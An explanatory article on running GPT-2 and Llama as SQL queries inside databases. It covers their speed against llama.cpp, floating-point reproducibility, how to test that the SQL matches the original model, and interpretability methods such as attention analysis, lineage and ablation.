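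Longer rows eventually stop improving speed. GPT-2's weights take up about 494 MB at 32 bits, and reading them from memory at 21 GB per second takes 0.024 seconds. At 64 weights per row, this reading time already exceeds the estimated time spent on rows. The estimate does not account for the decoding tests, where 128 weights per row was slower than 64. Sun and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the heavier calculation within each row.

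Storing vectors whole does not guarantee speed either. Bolenok's query does this, but it took 164 seconds on his New Year sentence, which needs about 10 million dot products. That works out to 16 microseconds per dot product. The arithmetic in a dot product of 768 numbers should take less than a tenth of a microsecond, so nearly all the time must have been spent on other work, such as moving vectors between steps and packing results into new ones.

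The row count also explains why DuckDB lost to llama.cpp on the 500-token prompt. Llama 3.1 8B has about 7 billion weights in its layers, so with 64 weights per row, each prompt token produces about 110 million joined rows, or 55 billion for the whole prompt. At 10 nanoseconds per row, spread over six cores, that would take about 90 seconds. Llama.cpp mainly spent its time in this test loading the weights, which it can do once for the whole prompt.

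### The later system and its smaller claim

Changing the table layout can reduce this work. *TranSQL+* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a summary of their paper for the database conference SIGMOD 2026, describes an optimisation called ROW2COL that makes the joins for matrix operations more efficient. It turns rows into columns, which puts pieces of a vector side by side.

A Llama weight vector of 4,096 numbers, for example, takes up 64 rows in chunks of 64. If those chunks became 64 columns of one row, the join would pair a token with that weight vector once instead of 64 times. The query would then add the 64 partial dot products within the row:

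```sql
SELECT t.pos, w.j,
       dot(t.piece0, w.piece0) + dot(t.piece1, w.piece1) + ... AS x
FROM tokens t CROSS JOIN weights w;
```

The multiplications stay the same, but the database has fewer rows to match and group. A real program might move only some of the chunks into columns, because very wide tables cause other problems.

Sun and colleagues report that the later system has up to 20 times lower prefill latency and up to 4 times higher decoding speed than its competitors. They tested it on Llama 3 8B and DeepSeekMoE against llama.cpp and DeepSpeed Inference, Microsoft's software for running large models. Both are best-case figures for computers with little memory and no GPU.

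| version | prefill | decoding |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | faster than llama.cpp below 500 tokens, slower at 500 | up to 30 times as fast |
| SIGMOD 2026 | up to 20 times lower latency | up to 4 times as fast |

The larger gain is now in prefill instead of decoding. One would expect this from a change that reduces the number of rows, since prefill has to process every token in the prompt. Decoding depends more on how quickly the weights are read from disk, which fewer rows do not speed up.

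The drop from 30 to 4 more likely came from a change in the comparison, such as a better-configured competitor or a different memory limit, since an added optimisation is unlikely to have made decoding in SQL seven times slower. Four is also the more plausible estimate of how much using a database helps. DuckDB's early time of just under 10 seconds was at most about twice the minimum for a 5 GB-per-second disk, so any program that reads the disk efficiently should come fairly close to that time.

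DeepSeekMoE is also an interesting test because, unlike in GPT-2, the weights it uses depend on the input. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the feed-forward layers consist of separate blocks called experts. A small calculation chooses a few experts for each token, and only those run.

SQL can express the choice of experts as a join. If the weight table has a column for the expert's number, the query keeps only the rows for the chosen experts. With a suitable index or separate files, the database doesn't have to read the other experts' weights from disk. This can save a lot of reading for one token, but the tokens in a long prompt may together use nearly all the experts.

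### Disks, smaller numbers and GPUs

Reading weights from disk is useful only when they don't fit in memory. Lecture slides published by DuckDB give read speeds for a 2023 laptop, from which one can calculate the time to read the 31 GB model once:

| source | speed | time for 31 GB |
|---|---|---|
| external SSD | 0.8 GB/s | 39 s |
| internal SSD | 5 GB/s | 6.2 s |
| memory | 21 GB/s | 1.5 s |

Each output token requires at least one such pass, so these times are lower limits no matter how fast the arithmetic is. A program that can keep the whole model in memory gains nothing by rereading it from disk.

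Making a model smaller is often a simpler way to fit it into memory. The 31 GB figure implies four bytes per weight, although Meta released Llama 3's weights in a two-byte format. Quantisation shrinks the weights further by rounding them to fewer bits. At 4 bits each, 8 billion weights take about 4 GB, plus a little for scaling factors, and would fit within the test's 8 GB limit. The laptop could read them from memory in about 0.2 seconds, allowing up to five tokens per second.

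Sun and colleagues used unquantised models throughout the February study and write that this does not affect the comparison. That may be true when both programs read from disk, but llama.cpp supports 4-bit models and would not have needed the disk with one of them. Someone who only wanted answers from Llama on the same computer would probably have chosen a 4-bit model. Rounding the weights can make the answers slightly worse, so the unquantised test still matters to users who need the original weights.

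The study also argues that many small processors lack hardware for low-precision arithmetic, which would cancel the benefit of quantisation. This objection is fair for arithmetic speed but not for storage, because a program can load 4-bit weights and convert them to higher precision just before multiplying. Sun and colleagues plan to add quantisation to their compiler.

The gap is even wider with GPUs. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU introduced in 2022, reads its memory at more than 3,000 GB per second. It could read all the weights of Llama 3 8B, at two bytes each, in about 5 milliseconds, which limits it to around 200 tokens per second for one user. The SQL version in 8 GB of memory took just under ten seconds to produce one token. These are very different machines, and the GPU figure is a calculated upper limit, but the comparison shows that SQL competes with slow ways of running a model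 on cheap hardware and not with a commercial chatbot.

Companies that serve many users also process their requests in batches. Most of a GPU's arithmetic units sit idle while it reads weights for a single token. If the GPU handles 32 requests together, it can read each weight once and use it 32 times, producing 32 tokens in little more time than one. A database can also batch requests by adding a column for the request number, which would save the same repeated reads. But every extra request adds as many joined rows as the first, so the bookkeeping grows with the batch.

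The timings for TranSQL+ measure how long one prompt takes, which suits its intended uses. Sun and colleagues intend it for hospital and defence computers cut off from the internet, old company servers, and small devices. Users in these settings may care more about avoiding new software than about speed. The benchmarks don't measure whether they would find a database easier to maintain than llama.cpp.

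### Keeping the model outside the query

Most database developers who want to use a language model from SQL call one that runs in other software, for example to write a five-word summary of each review in a table. That model can run on a GPU with quantised weights, or on another company's servers, without any change to the SQL.

Akillioglu and colleagues tried a fixed set of queries on three systems that use this arrangement: PostgreSQL with the pgAI extension, DuckDB with the FlockMTL extension, and a commercial system. The systems had difficulty running many of the queries. Speed is a particular concern because each row needs its own prompt and generated answer, so a short query on a big table can start millions of model runs.

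An exact translation into SQL would make that worse. If a five-word summary takes seven tokens, summarizing a thousand reviews takes 7,000. At ten seconds per token, TranSQL+ with 8 GB of memory would need more than 19 hours to generate the summaries, not counting the time to read the reviews.

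## Whether the query gives the same numbers as the original model

Studying a SQL version of a model is informative about the original only if both compute the same function. Even correct programs rarely agree to the last digit, so anyone comparing their outputs has to distinguish harmless rounding differences from mistakes.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer may have to round after every addition. Müller, Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible Floating-Point Aggregation in RDBMSs*, a study of sums in relational databases, illustrate the problem with a toy format that keeps three binary digits and drops the rest. In this format, numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.25 apart, numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.5 apart, and numbers between 4 and 8 are 1 apart. The sum of 1.25, 1.25 and 3.5 then depends on where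 one starts:

| order | first addition | second addition |
|---|---|---|
| (1.25 + 1.25) + 3.5 | 2.5, kept as 2.5 | 6, kept as 6 |
| 1.25 + (1.25 + 3.5) | 4.75, cut to 4 | 5.25, cut to 5 |

The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so its errors are much smaller, but they arise in the same way.

SQL's `SUM` does not specify the order in which rows are added. The database may add them in the order they are stored on disk, or split them among processor cores and combine the partial sums. Müller and colleagues added up three numbers in PostgreSQL, changed an unrelated column, and got a different result when they ran the same query again. PostgreSQL updates a row by writing a new copy and hiding the old one, so the change had moved a row and altered the order of addition.

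Such differences occasionally change the result. When Müller and colleagues ranked about 900,000 web pages with the PageRank algorithm and shuffled the input between runs, 10 to 20 pages swapped places with neighbours in the ranking because their scores were so close.

The storage layout determines how much of the addition order the database controls. Most of GPT-2's dot products add up 768 products. With one number per row, the database may add all 768 in any order. With 64 numbers per row, a function adds the products within each chunk, so the database can reorder only the 12 partial sums. Explain Extended stores whole vectors, so pgvector does these additions. The database still sets the order when it adds up the weighted value vectors in attention and computes the totals for softmax and normalisation.

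PostgreSQL users can set the order of addition by writing `SUM(x ORDER BY k)`, but Müller and colleagues note that sorting can be more than ten times slower than the usual way of grouping rows. They instead split every number into a multiple of a shared unit and a remainder. The multiples add up exactly, like whole numbers, so their order doesn't affect the sum. They then split the remainders the same way, using a smaller unit.

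In its simple form, this made grouping and summing 4 to 12 times slower. Collecting the values of each group and adding them in batches reduced the slowdown to 1.9 to 2.4 times. For complete queries in the database MonetDB, the extra time was as low as 2.7 per cent. A transformer would probably slow down by more, because it does little besides multiplying and adding.

A reproducible sum gives the same result every time the query runs. That result would still differ slightly from PyTorch's, because PyTorch rounds its sums differently.

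### Variation in ordinary language model software

The original model does not always give the same numbers either. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). The program always picked the highest-scoring token, so there was no deliberate randomness, but it produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times.

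All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

One study traced variation in a model's output for the same request to the number of requests that the server processes together. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, and a user cannot control how many other people are sending requests. A common explanation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, but when the study repeated one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, the results matched exactly.

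Thinking Machines Lab rewrote normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 generated texts came out the same. The change slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, generating 1,000 short texts took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better attention routine. The lab also got a training program and a text-generating program to agree bit for bit, so two programs can match exactly if both add in the same order.

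When someone runs GPT-2 in a database on their own computer, other users can't affect the order of additions, but the number of cores or the database's query plan still can. So can a key-value cache. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of attention that handles tokens in blocks of 32. A text of 128 tokens needs four blocks, but if 80 of the tokens come from the cache and the program handles the other 48 separately, it needs five, which changes the partial sums.

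### Departures in the PostgreSQL program

Explain Extended's query differs from the textbook formulas, or from OpenAI's program, in several places. Its causal mask adds minus ten billion where the formula has minus infinity, and it sets any exponential to zero if the exponent is below −745.13. Masked scores fall far below that cut-off, so almost every prompt triggers it. Even a four-token prompt has six masked pairs in every head.

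Neither shortcut changes the output. The smallest positive 64-bit floating-point number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and e to the power of −745.13 is about half of that, so anything smaller would round to zero anyway. In a program that uses 32-bit numbers throughout, the exponential rounds to zero once the exponent falls below about −104.

The mask would fail only if a hidden token's score exceeded all the permitted ones by nearly ten billion. The few query and key entries shown in Explain Extended lie between −3 and 4, and normalisation prevents any prompt from making them very large. OpenAI's GPT-2 code also uses ten billion instead of infinity.

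The query stores its vectors as 32-bit numbers, the same precision as OpenAI's published weights. PostgreSQL calculates means, square roots and exponentials in 64 bits before rounding the results to 32, which may make these steps slightly more accurate than in the original. Rounding differences could change the chosen token only if the top candidates had almost equal scores. After "PostgreSQL is great", the score of " for" is 0.797 above that of the comma. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of the same magnitude as these scores are about 0.000008 apart, so the lead is roughly 100,000 times that spacing. Rounding errors build up over the 12 layers, but are very unlikely to add up to 0.797.

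The tokenizer's adapted search pattern, however, can split a text into different pieces than the original does. One harmless change is that the new pattern keeps letters and digits together, so "GPT2" is one piece instead of two. The tokens come out the same because no token in the dictionary mixes letters and digits.

Repeated spaces do change the tokens. OpenAI's pattern has a rule that leaves the last space of a run attached to the following word. Claessens noticed that this rule never takes effect in PostgreSQL, which prefers the longest match and therefore takes all the spaces at once. She concluded that her DuckDB version could do without the rule. It does behave like the PostgreSQL query in this respect, but both differ from GPT-2. With two spaces before "great", the pieces are:

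| program | pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | "PostgreSQL", " is", " ", " great" |
| PostgreSQL query | "PostgreSQL", " is", two spaces, "great" |

GPT-2 has separate tokens for words with and without a leading space, so the model receives a different input. A blank line between paragraphs causes a similar problem, because OpenAI's pattern separates the two line breaks before a word, whereas the query keeps them together. These features are common in ordinary text, and their effect on the scores is probably much larger than any rounding error.

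For other alphabets, the result depends on which characters PostgreSQL counts as letters, which varies with the database's language settings. An underscore next to other punctuation may also end up in a different piece, which could affect program code.

Claessens's DuckDB version adds another error. GPT-2's tokenizer starts from bytes, and "é" is two bytes, 195 and 169. Her query instead looks up the character's Unicode number, 233, and finds the wrong byte. The euro sign's number, 8364, matches no row in a table of 256 bytes, so the join drops the character. The problem does not appear with the New Year prompt because it contains only plain English characters.

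### Designing an equivalence test

A good test first checks the parts that involve no rounding. Every weight in the database should equal the published weight exactly, and both tokenizers should return the same token numbers. The test texts should include ordinary sentences, double spaces, blank lines, accented letters and program code.

The next step is to run both programs on the same token numbers and compare the residual streams after each layer. Comparing there works better than comparing inside a layer, where a translation may legitimately rearrange the steps. For example, if a compiler has already divided the query weights by √128, the query vectors will differ by that factor, but the layer's output should be nearly the same.

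If both programs save their residual streams as tables, the comparison is itself a short query:

```sql
SELECT q.layer, COUNT(*) AS compared,
       MAX(ABS(q.x - r.x)) AS largest_gap
FROM query_stream q
JOIN reference_stream r USING (layer, pos, k)
GROUP BY q.layer
ORDER BY q.layer;
```

For a four-token prompt, the query should compare 3,072 pairs of numbers at each layer, or 39,936 in total including the input to the first layer. A lower count means rows are missing, which the join would otherwise hide. Rounding errors usually start small and grow gradually, while a forgotten bias or the wrong layer's weights would probably cause a sudden jump in the error. Feeding a later layer the reference program's input for that layer shows whether it has a mistake of its own.

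It is hard to choose how large a difference to allow between the query's numbers and the original model's. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a matrix row by another matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by as much as 1,669. Both calculations were legitimate. The products being added were as large as a million and most of them cancelled out, so the rounding error was large relative to the sum. A fixed limit such as 0.001 would therefore reject some correct programs, but a very loose limit would miss real mistakes.

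Running the reference program again with 64-bit numbers helps test whether rounding explains a difference between its output and the SQL version's. If the SQL version is about as far from this more precise result as the ordinary 32-bit program is, rounding can explain the difference. The reference must also use the same activation function. GPT-2 uses an approximation of GELU that turns 2 into 1.95460, while the exact function gives 1.95450. That gap is about 800 times the spacing between 32-bit numbers of this size, so comparing against the exact function could make a correct translation look faulty.

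After checking the layers, a test should compare all 50,257 next-token scores, because the top token can match even when the scores have large errors. In the example above, every score could be wrong by up to 0.39 and " for" would still have the highest score.

The last check is to compare whole generated texts, with both programs always choosing the highest-scoring token. Randomly sampled texts are a poor basis for comparison because, although Explain Extended's final query fixes PostgreSQL's random seed, a Python program would draw different numbers. Once one token differs, the two programs continue from different prompts, so the rest of the text is weak evidence of whether they compute the same function. It is more useful to know where the texts first differ and how close the top two scores were at that point. A near tie suggests rounding, as in the Feynman experiment, while a wide gap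 suggests a mistake.

To check later positions as well, one can give both programs the same finished text and compare their scores after every token. Both then read the same text throughout, even if they would have chosen different tokens early on. One can also check the test itself by deliberately breaking the SQL version, for instance by removing a bias, and confirming that the test fails.

### What the developers have published

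None of the implementations described so far appears to come with a full test against the original model. The Explain Extended post shows the most numbers. It prints parts of the vectors after the embedding step, inside the first layer and after the last layer, along with the five highest scores, but it gives no reference values. Anyone with a standard copy of GPT-2 could check the printed values against it.

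The post also lists probabilities for the prompt "I wish you a happy New", with " Year" at 0.967553, formatted like a Python program's output. The post does not identify the source of these numbers. If they came from a separate implementation, running the SQL query on the same prompt would be a useful check.

Claessens tested her tokenizer on "Hello" and "Hello world" and found one mistake, but not the reversed merging rule. For the model itself, she shows a plausible output sentence, which differs from the one in the original post. Readers can't tell from her code whether the calculation is right, because the printed version contains at least one error. It takes the attention keys from position 769 onwards of a vector with only 768 numbers. This is probably a misprint, since a program that did this would have no keys.

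Sun and colleagues write that their generated SQL "replicates the original LLM model's functionality" and focus their experiments on speed and memory. Their compiler translates one operation at a time by fixed rules, which makes some mistakes less likely than in handwritten code, but a wrong rule would affect every layer that uses it. The introduction to pg_gpt2 gives no measurements for its claim of bit-for-bit agreement with PyTorch.

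There is still fairly good evidence that these programs run GPT-2 or Llama, since a transformer with badly scrambled weights or a missing layer would be unlikely to write "all the best in your new year". But fluent text cannot rule out smaller errors, such as a slightly wrong normalisation constant, which would matter to someone using the tables to work out why the model gave one word a higher probability than another.

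## Tracing one prediction through the tables

A database running GPT-2 can store every intermediate number behind a prediction as a row. A user can then use these rows to try to work out why " for" scores highest after "PostgreSQL is great". The attention weights seem like the natural place to start, because each one links two tokens of the prompt.

### What an attention weight leaves out

Besides the attention weights of the first head in the first layer, Explain Extended prints the first three of the 64 numbers in each token's value vector. For the last token, " great", multiplying the weights by these values gives the amount that each token adds to the head's output:

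| token | weight | first number | second number | third number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Post" | 0.59 | −0.004 | +0.113 | +0.028 |
| "greSQL" | 0.19 | −0.060 | −0.012 | +0.003 |
| " is" | 0.12 | +0.031 | −0.032 | +0.036 |
| " great" | 0.10 | +0.018 | +0.002 | −0.010 |
| total | 1.00 | −0.015 | +0.071 | +0.057 |

"Post" has 59 per cent of the weight but adds less to the first number than any other token, because its value there is almost zero. " is" adds more to the third number than "Post" does, with a fifth of the weight. Three of the 64 numbers are too few to show which token matters most to this head, and the model has 143 other heads.

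Kobayashi et al. (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the same effect in BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once. They multiplied each attention weight by the vector it applies to and took the length of the result. In 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia, BERT put large weights on the markers that separate paragraphs, but the markers contributed little because their vectors were short. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although the weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

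GPT-2 gives the first token of a text a similarly large weight, whatever the token is. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran 300 texts of 40 tokens each through GPT-2 small. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text put 56 per cent of their attention on the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink, and Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that large language models tend to have one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) cites earlier work in which the early tokens that attracted this attention had short value vectors, so they added little to the output. The 0.59 on "Post" may be partly a sink, but sinks are weaker in the first layers, and a four-token prompt has few other tokens to receive the attention.

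The row names become misleading after the first layer. At the start, the vector for " is" contains only that token and its position. By the sixth layer, it also contains whatever earlier heads copied into it from "Post" and "greSQL", so a weight on the " is" row may have little to do with the word "is".

This mixing may help explain a result from before transformers became standard. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information from one word to the next. One such network judged a film review to be negative while attending mainly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of attention weights that fell mainly on "was" and left the prediction unchanged. In simpler networks that don't pass information between words, the weights agreed better with other measures of a word's importance.

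Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, ran a more direct test on GPT-2. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, and found no effect on the model's predictions. However, they confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, where it was 16 to 24 per cent. The predictions they tested depended on distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the shift may have been too small to matter.

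### Lineage

In a database, the lineage of an output row is the set of input rows that contributed to it. The lineage of Ana's grocery bill of 7 is four rows, two for her purchases of bread and milk and two for their prices. It would still be four rows if the table held a million customers, so anyone who doubts the bill has only those four to check.

Lineage does not record how the rows combine. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, therefore give each input row a symbol and carry the symbols through the query. A join multiplies the symbols of the rows it pairs. Where a query can produce the same output row in several ways, it adds them. (A semiring is a set of values with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction.) In one of their examples, two output rows have the same lineage, the input rows r and s, but different formulas:

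```
first output row:    2r² + rs
second output row:   2s² + rs
```

Setting s to 0 deletes that input row. The first formula becomes 2r², so the first output row remains. The second becomes 0, so its row disappears.

Sums need a further step, because deleting an input row changes the total without removing it. A department with *n* employees can have up to 2^*n* different salary totals, depending on which rows somebody deletes. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, avoid listing them all by attaching the symbols to the numbers inside the sum. Salaries of 20, 10 and 15 give:

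```
p1 ⊗ 20  +  p2 ⊗ 10  +  p3 ⊗ 15
```

The sign ⊗ pairs each symbol with its number. If every symbol is 1, the total is 45. Setting p3 to 0 changes the total to 30 without rerunning the query.

Finding GPT-2's scores without a certain weight in the same way would amount to running the model again. A forward pass puts its sums into exponentials and GELU functions, adds up the results, and repeats this for 12 layers. The formula would have to keep all these functions unevaluated, and they would all need to be evaluated after setting the weight's symbol to 0. *ProvSQL* (2025) describes a system that tracks provenance through sums, but it also restricts which aggregate functions a query may use.

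Plain lineage is easy to work out for a forward pass, but far too long to be useful. As the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*, the last token's calculation can read from the whole prompt. Softmax gives every permitted token a positive weight, and each matrix multiplication uses every number in the matrix. For the score of " for", this gives:

| stored numbers | in the model | in the lineage |
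|---|---|---|
| layers and final normalisation | 85,056,000 | 85,056,000 |
| token vectors | 38,597,376 | 3,840 |
| position vectors | 786,432 | 3,072 |

The lineage of the token's score includes 68 per cent of the model. Softmax uses the scores of all the other tokens to turn that score into a probability, so the lineage grows to 99.4 per cent, leaving out only the vectors for the 1,020 unused positions. Replacing " great" with another token would swap one row of 768 numbers and leave the rest of the lineage the same, so lineage can't explain why the two prompts get different scores. The lineage would be shorter in a model trained to have mostly zero weights.

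Some numbers in the lineage have no effect on the prediction. GPT-2 adds a bias to every key, which shifts a query's scores for all tokens by the same amount, and such a shift doesn't change the softmax result. Changing all 9,216 key biases in GPT-2 small would not alter its output, apart from rounding.

The lineage also depends on how the programmer wrote the query. Explain Extended's program pairs each token with later ones and then gives those pairs a weight of zero, so the later tokens are in the lineage of the vector for "Post" even though they cannot change it. The lineage would exclude them if the program applied the causal mask as a join condition.

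### Ranking contributions by size

Sorting the contributions helps more than listing them. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure takes one short query. Here `weights` holds the attention weights of one layer, and `f` holds each value vector after its head's share of the output matrix has turned it into 768 numbers:

```sql
SELECT w.head, w.j, w.w * SQRT(SUM(f.x * f.x)) AS size
FROM weights w
JOIN f ON f.head = w.head AND f.pos = w.j
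WHERE w.i = 4
GROUP BY w.head, w.j, w.w
ORDER BY size DESC;
```

For the last token of the four-token prompt, this returns 48 rows, one for each pair of head and token. Ranking the rows by contribution can give a very different order from ranking them by attention weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. Feed-forward features can be included in the same ranking by contribution, because each adds its writing vector multiplied by a single number.

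A large contribution may have no net effect on the score of " for", either because another contribution cancels it or because it points in a direction that affects only other tokens' scores.

### Splitting the final score

Because layers only add to the residual stream, one can split the final score into parts. The final vector is the sum of 26 vectors: the token vector, the position vector, and two additions from each of the 12 layers. If *e* is the embedding of " for" and *s* is the standard deviation of the final vector:

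```
score = shift · e  +  sum over the 26 parts of
                      ( scale × (part − mean of part) / s ) · e
```

Explain Extended's recursive query already keeps the stream after every layer, so subtracting one layer's rows from the next layer's gives what the next layer added. To separate attention's contribution from the feed-forward step's, the query would also have to save the stream between the two steps.

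It is usually better to break down the difference between two scores than a single score, since only the differences affect the probabilities. Replacing *e* with the embedding of " for" minus that of the comma breaks down the 0.797 by which " for" leads the comma into parts, some positive and others negative.

The split is exact only because every part uses the same *s*, which depends on all the parts. Suppose the final vector has just two numbers and is the sum of two parts, (3, −3) and (1, −1). The sum, (4, −4), has a standard deviation of 4, so it normalises to (1, −1). If the score is the first number, the split assigns 0.75 to the first part and 0.25 to the second. But without the second part, the vector would be (3, −3), which also normalises to (1, −1), so the score would stay the same even though the split assigned a quarter of it to the part removed.

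*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 that run without normalisation and so don't have this problem. But they are not quite the same models as the originals. In the usual GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, while in the version without normalisation it stays between about 300 and 500.

The split also counts only what each layer writes directly into the final vector. If layer 9 can raise the score of " for" only because of something layer 3 wrote, the split still attributes that increase to layer 9.

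### Changing rows and running the model again

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested what causes GPT-2's attention sink by changing one part of the model at a time:

| change | average attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| none | 0.563 |
| first position's vector replaced with the second's | 0.017 |
| first token's vector set to zero | 0.561 |
| all query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| three selected columns of key weights set to zero | 0.367 |
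| three random columns of key weights set to zero | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the position and very little on the word. Ran-Milo and colleagues trace it to the first feed-forward layer, which turns the first position's vector into one with a few very large entries. The query biases and key weights respond strongly to those entries, which raises the first position's score whichever token attends to it. The three selected columns are the ones that read these entries.

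They worked with a standard copy of GPT-2, but the most effective change would take one update to the position table in Explain Extended's database:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE wpe
SET values = (SELECT values FROM wpe WHERE place = 1)
WHERE place = 0;
-- run the forward pass and read the attention weights
ROLLBACK;
```

The last line restores the original row.

Other edits have side effects. GPT-2 also uses its token vectors to score continuations, so setting the row for "Post" to zero would give "Post" a score of exactly 0. The best normal score after "PostgreSQL is great" is −85.4, so the model would predict "Post" with near certainty. Deleting a position's row makes the join drop that token from the prompt. Deleting a feature's row leaves the next vector with 3,071 numbers instead of 3,072, and the query fails.

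An edit that runs without errors can still mislead, because it may put the model in a state that never occurred in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and training has prepared the model for those interventions. Almost no edit to GPT-2 would meet the training condition. A substitute can also have a meaning of its own. In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya replaced function words with line breaks, which they acknowledge can carry structure.

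A gentler method is to copy a value from another prompt. One could run "PostgreSQL is great" and "PostgreSQL is slow", then rerun the first, replacing one head's output with its output from the second. If the scores move towards those of the second prompt, that head accounts for some of the difference between them. The copied vector is one that the head produces on ordinary text, though its combination with the rest of the first prompt may be unusual.

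None of this requires SQL. Researchers usually attach hooks to a PyTorch model instead. Hooks are functions that run whenever a chosen layer finishes and can save or replace its output. A database makes it easier to store the results together and compare them. With a column for the prompt, one query could find the heads whose attention to the first token varies most across a thousand texts. At 40 tokens per text, GPT-2's attention weights would fill 118 million rows, which a database can handle, and its hidden-unit outputs would fill about 1.5 billion.

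Speed is the main drawback. Claessens measured 7.46 seconds per run in PostgreSQL. At that rate, switching off each of the 144 heads in turn would take 18 minutes for a single prompt, and doing the same for all 36,864 feed-forward features would take more than three days. PyTorch can also calculate gradients, which estimate for every feature at once what effect a small change would have. An ordinary SQL query produces no gradients unless somebody writes the backward calculation too, as the developer of pg_gpt2 did.

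### How much is full visibility worth?

When a model's internal values are visible, people can check claims about it. Someone who thinks the 0.59 on "Post" shows that the word is important can look up the value vector, change a row, and see whether they are right. Ran-Milo and colleagues ruled out the word itself as the cause of the sink by setting its vector to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. This test is impossible on a commercial model that returns only text.

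Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) gives reasons to expect less from tracing a prediction. Lipton distinguishes several meanings of "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. GPT-2 in SQL is neither, because a short prompt takes hundreds of millions of multiplications and most of the numbers have no known intuitive meaning.

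In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how useful full access is. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran three video games, and could record the state of every transistor at every moment. They analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods and also removed transistors one at a time, but these methods revealed little about how the chip works. They found some transistors that only one of the games needed. Calling one of these the "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because it does a simple job, such as part of an addition, that the other games happened not to depend on.

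This is a strong warning against reading too much into a single edited row. It is a weaker argument against visibility, because engineers do understand the 6502. They understand it in terms of adders and registers, which a list of transistor states does not identify. Nobody has a comparable design for GPT-2, so researchers have to propose the larger parts themselves and test those proposals against the stored numbers.

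The attention sink example shows that this can work for a narrow question, with controls such as the three random columns. But the answer may not apply to other transformers. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many have no query biases and still put much of their attention on the first token.

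## Searching a model's weights as if they were a database

Before anyone tried to search a model's weights directly, researchers were building databases to store its activations, which take up a lot of space. *MISTIQUE*, by Vartak, da Trindade and colleagues (2018), lets developers query a model's intermediate results to find where it goes wrong. For each query, it chooses between rerunning the model and reading stored values. It reduced the storage needed for neural networks to as little as a sixth and made queries up to 210 times as fast.

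*DeepBase*, by Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2019), finds hidden units that follow a rule the user defines. For example, a user might write a function that marks the verbs in a text, and the system finds units whose activations rise and fall with those marks. It ran up to 72 times as fast as a standard Python program. *DeepEverest*, by He, Daum and colleagues (2021), finds the inputs that activate a chosen group of neurons most strongly, or those that activate the group most similarly to a given input. It sped up single queries by up to 63 times, using less than 20 per cent of the space needed to store every activation.

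All three systems have to run the model on a collection of inputs, whereas a weight index can be searched without any inputs and without running the model. In April 2026, the programmer Chris Hay presented *LARQL*, which reorganises a model's weights into files that people can search with commands resembling SQL. Its slogan is "The model IS the database". daax-dev's *LLMs Are Databases* (2026), a summary of Hay's video, goes further and claims that language models are physically graph databases, or networks of facts such as France → capital → Paris.

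### Features as keys and values

The idea behind LARQL, that a feed-forward layer can act as a memory, is as old as the transformer. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits it to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2017. Each feature's reading vector is a key, and its writing vector is the value the layer returns when the key matches. Attention weights have to sum to 1, but feature activations don't, so one strong match does not weaken the others.

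In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what these keys and values contain. They used a 16-layer model with 4,096 features per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 randomly chosen features, they found the 25 training texts that activated it most strongly and asked a graduate student in language processing to look for patterns shared by at least three of those texts.

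The students found at least one pattern for every feature. One feature in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to texts about television shows. Most features had more than one, with an average of 3.6.

To read the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each writing vector by the model's output embeddings, which ranks the vocabulary by how much the feature raises each token's score. They checked whether the top token was the next token in the text that activated the feature most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In the upper layers, the share of matches rose to 3.5 per cent, nearly 9,000 times the rate expected by chance. In one of the best cases, a feature in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92 per cent of the 50 texts that activated the feature most.

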